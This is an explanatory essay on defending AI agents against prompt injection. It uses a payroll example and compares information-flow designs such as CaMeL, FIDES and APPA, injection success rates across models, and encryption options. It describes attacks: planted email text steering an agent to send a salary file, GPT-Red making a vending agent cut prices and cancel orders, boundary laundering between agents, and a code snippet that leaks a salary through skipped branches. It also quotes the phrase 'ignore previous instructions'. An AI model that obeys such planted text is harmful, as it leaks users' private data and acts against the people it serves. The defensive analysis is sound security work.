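Keeping A and B suits Ana best, since she can still get summaries of all her mail. This choice would stop the salary file from going to the stranger unless she approved the message. It wouldn't stop the request in March if the accountant's address is on the trusted list. Ana could also develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured, and Meta lists a user who confirms without reading as one way its rule can fail.

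The rule lets an agent change combinations partway through a session. It could search the web first and then open private files, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. Ana's assistant could look up hotel prices and then compare them with her travel budget. Text planted on a hotel's page could distort the comparison but couldn't make the assistant send the budget anywhere.

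The company could also use two agents, one that reads outside mail and has no tools, and another that has tools and never reads the mail. This works only if whatever passes between them can't carry instructions. If the first agent writes a free-form summary for the second, the summary may include the stranger's request. If the first agent can only pick from a fixed list, such as "wants the travel policy", "wants an expense form" or "other", the stranger has much less influence over the second. Ana then has to handle everything marked "other" herself.

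Some useful tasks can't be split. To answer a supplier who asks why an invoice is still unpaid, an assistant has to read the supplier's email, open the payment records and send a reply. Meta expects trouble with such tasks, especially when an agent runs in the background with nobody to approve its actions. Neither Meta nor Willison measured how much everyday work remains possible under these limits, so a company has to list its own tasks to find out.

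### Checking who wrote the text

The permission check could also consider whose text led to the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. In Ana's case, that isn't enough, because the token correctly names her as the person the assistant acts for even when the assistant follows the stranger's email. Only a record of where the text came from, the second of the two records that Surapani and colleagues propose, would distinguish the stranger's instructions from Ana's.

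Web browsers face a similar problem, because most pages load programs from other companies. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a browser records which address each program came from. The page's owner can restrict which programs it loads, and the browser limits which data each one can read. Agents usually have no reliable label for the source of an instruction and no dependable way to confine it. A page's owner also decides in advance what to include, while Ana leaves her request incomplete and expects the assistant to find the rest in her mail.

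David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its rights drop to that person's rights. If *E* is the set of actions the assistant could take for Ana, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the rights of everyone whose text is in the model's input, it keeps only

*E*′ = *E* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

On the morning when Ben asks for the travel policy, the rule works as follows:

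| Text in the model's input | Open the travel policy | Open the salary file | Send company mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's request and Ben's email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana's request, Ben's email and the stranger's email | No | No | No |

The stranger's attack fails. The request in March also fails, because nobody with an outside mailbox may open the salary file, including people Ana sometimes sends it to. The rule therefore stops a call that the recipient list allowed.

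But the assistant also can't send Ben the travel policy once it has read the stranger's email. To avoid this, the runtime can sort the mail by sender before the model sees any of it. One session reads Ben's email and sends him the policy. Another reads the outside mail without any tools and gives Ana a summary. She loses any help that combines an outsider's request with company data or company mail:

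- The assistant can tell her that a supplier has asked about an invoice, but it can't look up the payment and reply.
- It can report that a job applicant is free on Tuesday, but it can't check her calendar and confirm the interview.
- It can't use a customer's email to decide which company document to open.

She can still do each of these herself, or type a new request in her own words. In a job that is mostly answering outsiders, she would save little time.

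The rule, taken literally, is stricter than the table suggests. Ben isn't allowed to read Ana's mailbox or send mail in her name, so the assistant should lose those rights too after reading an email from him. Company documents cause the same problem. If a trainee edited the travel policy, the assistant would have only the trainee's rights after opening it. An operator has to decide which rights count. David C's practical version is looser, in that a model that processes mail from unknown outsiders shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

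The rule also depends on who wrote the text, which the sender's address doesn't always show. If Ben forwards the stranger's email, the address is Ben's, but the stranger wrote the planted text. The runtime should treat forwarded passages, quotations and attachments as the work of an unknown outsider unless it can establish otherwise. If an attacker takes over another payroll manager's account, the label will be wrong and the rights will include the salary file. Even a correct label doesn't stop a dishonest payroll manager, who has the same rights as Ana.

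The stranger can also still influence what Ana reads. She might read in a false summary that the accountant's address has changed, and then send the salary file to that address herself. Dropping the assistant's rights keeps it from acting on the stranger's text but doesn't make its answers reliable.

Removing rights from the whole session can block unrelated work because of one email from a stranger. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can avoid this by labeling individual pieces of data instead.

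### How often newer models still give in

If models reliably ignored planted instructions, other people's text could no longer cause unwanted calls. Models have improved a great deal. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a July test of indirect injection, in which each attacker had up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
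|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan, the security company that built the test, has since launched a public tracker of its measurements. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with 2.3% and 2.5% of attackers succeeding within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses an open model to keep its data on its own machines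 may therefore take on a much higher risk of injection.

Browser agents have also become more resistant to prompt injection. VentureBeat compared attack success rates from Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's safety tests. Without added safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, but attackers don't pick at random, so the real upper limit is harder to know.

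An attack's failure in one setting is weak evidence that it will fail in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, it still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

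In these figures, repeating an attack helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, but the measured rate was well below that even after 200. Some test cases therefore probably resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results with the same pattern. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, not the 99% expected from independent attempts. An attacker who fails at one task may do better by trying a different task than by rewording the prompt.

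OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that the attacker is rewarded for making a defending model fail, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on such attacks, scored above 97% on several indirect injection tests, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on it succeeded.

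That record and the 20.0% in the table can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model that resists 98.5% of attempts has about a 20% chance of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts. The tests also use different attacks, and a model may resist the attacker it trained against better than an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

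An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The agent's job includes setting prices and handling orders, so a check on which tools it may use would have allowed all three actions. A minimum price for each item, or a rule that only the buyer can cancel an order, would have helped.

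Researchers reported in October 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most of those that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. Opus 5 does far better, but if a stranger sent 300 employees an email that worked 0.2% of the time, the expected number of successes would be 0.6. A company might accept that risk for a misplaced calendar entry, which someone can correct, but not for a leaked salary file, which nobody can get back.

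David C suggests that a company ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He distrusts filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder but doesn't stop them.

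He also recommends logging what the model reads, what it writes and which tool calls it makes. Attackers usually need several attempts to find a wording that works, and the failed calls can reveal the attack. Ana's employer might notice that assistants across the company had started trying to open payroll files and being refused. A successful attempt may leave no such warning, because an assistant that is allowed to open the file and send it produces two ordinary log entries.

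## Permissions that follow the data

A check based only on the caller, the operation and the values can't distinguish Ana's December request to send the accountant the salary file from the planted request in March. Information-flow control bases the check on labels as well. Software attaches them to each piece of data when it enters the system, preserves them as tools and models copy, combine or summarise the data, and compares them with a policy before a tool runs.

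### Two labels and how they combine

The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. Security engineers usually call these properties confidentiality and integrity. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace them to two older security models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for trust.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to label data that comes from several sources. If one piece has readers *R*₁ and trust level *t*₁, and another has *R*₂ and *t*₂, the combined label is

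(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

Only people who may read both pieces can read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces are. In Ana's case the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Travel policy | All staff | Trusted |
| Salary file | Payroll managers, finance directors | Trusted |
| Stranger's email | Ana, the stranger | Untrusted |
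| Anything based on both the salary file and the stranger's email | Ana | Untrusted |

Any part of a model's input can end up in its output, so the software normally gives the output the combined label of everything the model read, even if the model has completely reworded the material.

### The check before a tool runs

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the trust policy, an action with consequences, such as sending mail, can go ahead only if the decision to take it and all the values in the call are trusted. Under the secrecy policy, data can go only to people on its list of readers. Suppose Ana's employer applies both, and has added the outside accountant to the salary file's readers:

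| Call | Secrecy policy | Trust policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy to Ben, before the model has read any mail | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Salary file to the address in the stranger's email | Fails | Fails | Blocked |
| Salary file to the accountant in December, at Ana's request | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Salary file to the accountant in March, because of planted text | Passes | Fails | Blocked |
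| Travel policy to Ben, after the model has read the stranger's email | Fails | Fails | Blocked |

The secrecy policy blocks the stranger's attack because the stranger isn't permitted to read the salary file, and the trust policy blocks it because the address came from an untrusted email. The March request passes the secrecy policy, just as it passed the check against the list of approved recipients, but the trust policy blocks it.

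In the last row, a message that Ana asked for is blocked. The rule that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends would block it too. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. Both build on Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*, in which a second, *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools.

### CaMeL writes the whole program first

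CaMeL is a 2025 design from a group that includes Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. A simplified program for Ana's request might be:

```
mail = read_mail(folder="inbox", since="today")
from_ben = [m for m in mail if m.sender == "Ben"]
wanted = ask_reader("Which document does Ben want?", from_ben)
file = search_documents(query=wanted)
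send_mail(to="Ben", attachment=file)
```

1. The planning model receives Ana's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It never reads an email. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out, the descriptions have to specify the format of each tool's results, because the program must handle results that the model hasn't seen.
2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, executes the first two lines. It stores the emails as values and records where each one came from and who may read it.
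3. For the third line, the quarantined model reads Ben's email and answers "travel policy". The interpreter records that this answer depends on Ben's email.
4. The interpreter searches for the document and records that the choice of file depends on the answer.
5. Before sending, it applies the company's policy for `send_mail`. The recipient came from Ana's request, and Ben may read the travel policy, so the mail goes out.

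The stranger's email can't add a line to this program because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. That protection comes from separating the two models and doesn't need labels.

The labels are needed when an attacker tampers with a value inside a legitimate program. Suppose Ben has forwarded the stranger's email, and its text makes the quarantined model answer "salary file" instead. The program would then attach the salary file to the message for Ben. The interpreter can block that message because Ben isn't one of the file's readers.

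*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a document instructed, which is outside the design's stated scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

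### FIDES labels what the planner reads

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time rather than committing to a whole program. Its planning model receives the result of each step before choosing the next, as an ordinary agent does. The software keeps a label for the planner's *context*, meaning everything the model has read so far.

When a tool returns data that would make this label stricter, FIDES stores the data and gives the planner only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents, or read them itself. If it reads them, the context takes on their label, and the policy may block later actions.

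In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and only this answer reaches the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a second stored value, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email can still cause a false "yes" and an unwanted event, but it can't use a yes-or-no answer to send the planner an instruction, such as one to forward a file.

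| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whole program before any tool runs | One step at a time |
| Labels | On each value in the program | On the planner's context and each stored value |
| Can the planner read untrusted text? | No | Yes, but its context then becomes untrusted |

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. With its policy checks off, FIDES still let 21 through, about as many as AgentDojo's tool filter. With the checks on, none succeeded. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but they prevented much more of its legitimate work. The table gives the share of user tasks completed without an attack:

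| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average. The advantage was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and made better use of the stored values. Much of the remaining loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

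The perfect security result calls for some caution, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. The tested version of FIDES also didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed formats such as yes or no.

### What the checks cost in later tests

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks using newer models, with CaMeL's policies switched off and on. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times without an attack. They also planned 432 attack runs for each row below, and the attack counts include only the runs that finished.

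| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the confidence interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%.

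Most attacks failed even without the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 are a better test of the policies, since the program already contained everything the attack needed.

Other designs have shown similar losses. Girrens and Wang's SPA, which also plans before it reads anything, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. Garby and colleagues cite a third system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without similar policies and 8 with them. In all three cases, a large part of the problem is that legitimate work often depends on outside information.

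### Finding a way around a block

An agent loses less work if the software offers it a safe alternative when it blocks a call. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that does this. It uses the same two labels and responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways forward:

- complete an earlier step that the policy requires
- get approval for this one call
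- run an approved transformation, such as removing names from a file
- read the untrusted data in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation

The child branch can return only a fixed set of fields, such as a yes-or-no answer, a number within a range or a choice from a list. The software discards everything else the child read.

This could help with the supplier who asks Ana why an invoice is still unpaid. A child branch reads the email and returns an invoice number. The main agent looks up the payment and replies to the address in the company's own records. A dishonest supplier could give a competitor's invoice number, but the secrecy policy blocks the reply if each payment record lists its permitted readers. The company still has to choose to trust an invoice number from an outsider's email for this purpose.

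APPA also checks for secrets that a tool is about to read. One of the test tools, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Before the call, the agent's context contains nothing secret, so a check of the context's current label would allow the email. APPA adds the ledger's label before deciding whether to allow the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system with three recent models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 short tasks based on a published list of security risks for agents, and Bench-Corp has 20 longer office scenarios. In half the runs, the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data, which made the attacks more likely to work.

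| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded against APPA | Tasks APPA completed | Attack success in permissive controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 0 of 720 | 64.2% to 76.7% | 40.0% to 69.2% |
| Bench-Corp | 0 of 600 | 87% to 91% | 30.0% to 39.5% |

On Bench-Corp, the permissive controls completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, so protection reduced task completion very little. The ways forward account for much of this. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35.0% of tasks when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested remedies, and 56.5% when they removed child branches. No attacks succeeded in either case.

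These results are promising but come from APPA's own developers. Bench-Corp tests approvals, required steps and similar features that APPA was built to handle, and the 600 runs repeat the same 20 scenarios. Two configurations based on FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, but the policies APPA's developers wrote for them left out several of the benchmark's constraints. An independent team could test APPA on a company's existing tasks, which weren't designed around APPA's features.

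### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a main agent has to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent reads the applicant database and another sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

1. The database agent retrieves the records. Its planning model never reads them, so the planted text has no effect.
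2. The main agent has a quarantined model summarise the records. The planted text survives in the summary.
3. The main agent asks the messaging agent to "send this summary to Julie" and pastes in the summary.
4. The messaging agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model reads the planted text and writes a program that also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

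Untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another, even if each agent follows CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they move to the next agent.

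Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked cases per model in each configuration. They set no security policies, so the results measure only the separation between planning and reading:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
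| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models had smaller drops of 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

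### Tasks that follow a document's instructions

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to work through a month-end checklist in a shared document. CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before the checklist is read, so it lacks the information to choose which steps to include. FIDES can open the checklist, but if strangers or junior staff can edit it, the context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most of the steps.

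How often this matters depends on the type of task. Costa and colleagues estimated how often the right sequence of actions in AgentDojo depended on what the agent found: 5% of Workspace tasks and 10% of Travel tasks, but about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of Banking tasks.

A capable planning model may write a program that gets around the restriction. In the CaMeL reruns without policies, the planning model wrote a program that read a file line by line and included a branch for every tool the file might mention. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, even though the planning model had never read the file, and two attacks succeeded this way.

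Garby and colleagues allow such tasks more openly, through *endorsement*, an explicit step in a program that marks an untrusted value as trusted. The planning model has to write the endorsement before it reads any outside data, so nothing in that data can prompt the model to add one. Their test agent completed 64.6% to 75% of the banking tasks with endorsement available. When they retested two models without it, completion rates fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The agent also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its higher completion rate isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's.

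Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. In both, the user asked it to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same file. The program can require the payee to be on an approved list, or Ana can check the bill herself.

### Leaks through branches and retries

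A program can reveal a secret without copying it. If it sends a stranger a message only when Ben's salary is above $60,000, the message gives the answer even if its text is just "hello". CaMeL blocks this simple version because the decision to send depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues found a version that it misses. Adapted to Ben's salary, it works like this:

```
above = True
low = True
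if salary > 60000: low = False
if low: above = False
if above: send_mail(to="stranger@example.com", body="hello")
```

If Ben earns more than $60,000, the third line changes `low` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `above` remains true and keeps its public label. CaMeL allows the message, and the stranger learns that Ben earns more than $60,000. If he earns less, `above` becomes false and no message arrives. The leak occurs because CaMeL updates labels only for lines that run, but a skipped line can also carry information.

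The stranger can't simply email this program to Ana, because the planning model won't read the email. A program could still leak data by accident, or because a malicious tool description influenced the planning model.

FIDES tracks secrets that an agent copies into a message, but it deliberately doesn't track what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking this too would require banning nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

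Retries can turn a small leak into a large one. When a CaMeL program fails, software outside the interpreter requests a new program and tries again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and nothing tracks these facts across attempts. Seventeen of them are enough to identify any whole-dollar salary below $131,072.

Garby and colleagues designed their programming language, LLMbda, to prevent both problems. It stops a program that tries to change a public value inside a branch that depends on a secret. Their agent also corrects its mistakes in practice runs on artificial data before it touches real accounts, so the retries reveal nothing about those accounts. A computer has checked the proofs that secrets can't influence public results in this language, except that an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

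### Wrong labels

All these guarantees assume that the labels are right. The person or program that assigns them can make mistakes, as when Ben forwards the stranger's email and the software labels it as Ben's own. Label-tracking software can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter and also fails to track skipped lines.

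Labels also have to stay with data that an agent saves for later. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the saved details have lost their label, the agent may treat the account number as trustworthy. SPA stores the label with the data and gives the planning model only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". In tests that spread attacks over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

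Many existing tools supply no labels. APPA records their results as "unknown" and lets the agent continue until it tries a call that depends on the missing label. An approved program must then assign the label, or APPA blocks the call. A company can therefore label its most sensitive tools first, but it still has to label them correctly.

Correct labels also don't make the assistant's answers reliable, since a planted instruction can still distort the quarantined model's summary.

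### Who may permit a release

Combining data can only make a label stricter. If the assistant calculates the company's average salary from the salary file, only payroll managers and finance directors may read the result, even though the company prints that figure in its annual report. Someone has to be able to add readers, a step security engineers call *declassification*.

A company could treat Ana's own request as permission. Costa and colleagues note that if a company enforces the trust policy without the secrecy policy, secret data can leave only when trusted text caused the call, so the release is probably intentional. Ana could then send the salary file to a new accountant without asking an administrator. She could also send it to the wrong person because of a typo, and no check would stop her.

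APPA's approvals are narrower. An authorised person or program approves one exact call, including its recipient and contents, and the approval doesn't change any labels or carry over to later calls. If the approver is a person, though, frequent requests could cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured among users of its coding agent.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that intercepts every attempt by an agent to write or share something. When a decision requires judgement, FlowSeal gives a separate model only the protected records and the proposed output, without the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and even 3.3% would be high for a salary file. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The tests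 covered manipulation through ordinary requests but not prompt injection.

Endorsement and declassification need separate permissions. Ana might trust an invoice number from a supplier's email, but that shouldn't let the supplier read anything new. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value in their language can't weaken its secrecy label.

### Products that use these labels

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes trust labels with two values and secrecy labels with three: public, private and tied to a user's identity. The framework carries these labels through tool calls and checks them before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still need suitable policies, as the poor results of Kravchenko and colleagues' own configurations show. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers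 to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection could make the agent do anything it is able to do for its user.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses trust labels in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on software projects. According to GitHub, its gateway checks who wrote each issue or comment and whether the project has accepted the content into its main code. The gateway removes anything below the chosen trust level before it reaches the model, and logs what it removed. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says the filter is built on a broader system of secrecy and trust labels, similar to FIDES.

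Removing untrusted text is simpler than tracking it, but it also removes anything useful in that text. Limiting Ana's assistant to mail from trusted senders would have the same drawback. If the project's owner lowers the trust level so that the agent can answer the public, security depends more on other limits. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration attack that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026. In the attack, a public issue steered an agent that could read private projects and post public comments. Aident recommends both filtering by author and limiting the agent to the current project, so that a steered agent has no other private code to reveal.

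## Encryption of stored and transmitted data

Encryption can keep an agent from revealing a file by making the file unreadable to it. Whether this protects the salary file from Ana's own assistant depends on who can obtain the key. In most systems the document store can obtain it, so encrypting the file on disk doesn't stop the stranger's attack.

### Who can obtain the key

*Disk encryption* protects a whole drive with a key that the computer loads when it starts. A thief who takes the drive gets unreadable data. While the computer is running, any program with permission to open a file receives its decrypted contents.

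*Database encryption* covers a whole database or some of its columns. Someone who copies the database files can't read the encrypted data without the key. The database software usually has the key, so anyone allowed to query the salary table gets the salaries. If a payroll application encrypts the salary column before storing it, the database's administrators can't read that column, but the application can.

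Cloud services often use two layers of keys. A *data key* encrypts each file, and a *master key* encrypts the data key. If *F* is the file, *k* the data key and *K* the master key, the document store keeps

*C* = Enc(*k*, *F*) and *W* = Enc(*K*, *k*)

With *customer-managed keys*, Ana's employer controls *K* through a key service. When her assistant requests the salary file, the following happens:

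1. The document store checks the assistant's token and Ana's right to open the file.
2. It sends *W* to the key service.
3. The key service checks that the document store may use *K*, decrypts *W* and returns *k*.
4. The document store decrypts the file and sends it to the runtime over an encrypted connection.
5. The runtime adds the salaries to the model's input.

These steps are the same whether Ana or the stranger's email caused the request. The employer can log each use of *K*. It can also disable *K* if it no longer trusts the cloud provider, but doing so also locks Ana out of her files.

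*Encrypted connections* normally use TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". The two ends agree on a temporary key that nobody between them can obtain, but both ends can read everything, including the stranger's email.

With *client-side encryption*, the user's device encrypts a file before uploading it, and the storage provider never receives a usable key.

| Attacker | Disk or database encryption | Customer-managed keys | Encrypted connection | Client-side encryption |
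|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Stopped, if the key isn't on the disk | Stopped | Not affected | Stopped |
| Eavesdropper on the network | Not affected | Not affected | Can't read the content, but sees its size and timing | Can't read the file |
| Cloud administrator | Can often read data on a running system | Leaves a record, and the company can cut off access | Not affected | Can't read the file |
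| Another customer of the same cloud | Stopped mainly by permission checks | Stopped if a fault exposes only the stored, encrypted data | Not affected | Can't read the file |
| Author of injected text | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped only if the assistant can't obtain the key or the decrypted file |

### Keeping the key from the provider

Google Workspace, Google's office software, offers client-side encryption for files in Drive. According to *Google Workspace CSE Resources*, documentation from Thales, a key service provider, the browser encrypts a file before sending it to Google. Google stores the encrypted file and an encrypted copy of the file's key. An outside key service controls the top-level key, which Google's servers can't access.

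Google normally encrypts files in transit and at rest, but can still read them. It can't decrypt client-side encrypted files, according to Google's *Get started with encrypted files in Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides*. An assistant that runs on Google's servers without access to the key service should therefore be unable to read the salary file. If the stranger's email caused the assistant to attach the stored file to a message, the stranger would receive encrypted data without the key.

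The employer decides who can use the keys. Google's *Client-side encryption FAQ* notes that a company can revoke a user's access even to keys that the user generated. The employer could also let Ana open the file in her browser without giving her assistant any way to request the key.

The protection ends once Ana's device decrypts the file. An assistant running on her laptop might be able to read the open document or a downloaded copy. Google's *Client-side encryption user experience overview* warns that if someone decrypts a file into a folder that syncs with Drive, Drive will store it in clear text. On iPhones and iPads, the Drive viewer hides decrypted content during screen recording, partly to keep AI models such as Gemini from capturing it.

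Ana also can't use the assistant to work on that file, for example to check this month's payroll for errors. Client-side encryption suits files that the assistant rarely has to read.

### Permission to view but not to extract

Microsoft 365 gives a company finer control over how an assistant uses a file. A *sensitivity label*, such as "Confidential", marks a document or email and can also encrypt it. The encryption comes with *usage rights* for each reader, including VIEW, which allows opening the document, and EXTRACT, which allows copying from it. According to Microsoft, the user must have both rights before its assistant Copilot can return text from encrypted content. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can only offer a link, and the user has to open the file themselves.

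| Protection on the salary file | Can Copilot summarise it for Ana? | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Yes | There is no limit |
| Encrypting label, with VIEW and EXTRACT | Yes | There is no limit |
| Encrypting label, with VIEW only | No, but it can give her a link | Software that respects the missing right |
| Label without encryption, plus a rule that excludes labelled files | No, but it can give her a link | Software that reads the label and applies the rule |
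| Double Key Encryption | No | A key that Microsoft doesn't have |

Double Key Encryption requires two keys, and the customer keeps one of them. Copilot doesn't return files encrypted this way, and it is unavailable in an Office app while such a file is open in that app.

Removing EXTRACT would limit the stranger's attack, but not if Ana created and encrypted the file. The person who applies the encryption becomes the file's owner and always has every usage right, so Copilot can always return the text to that person. A finance director could apply the label instead, but then the director's own Copilot could read the file. Without EXTRACT, Ana also couldn't copy figures into another document, which her job may require.

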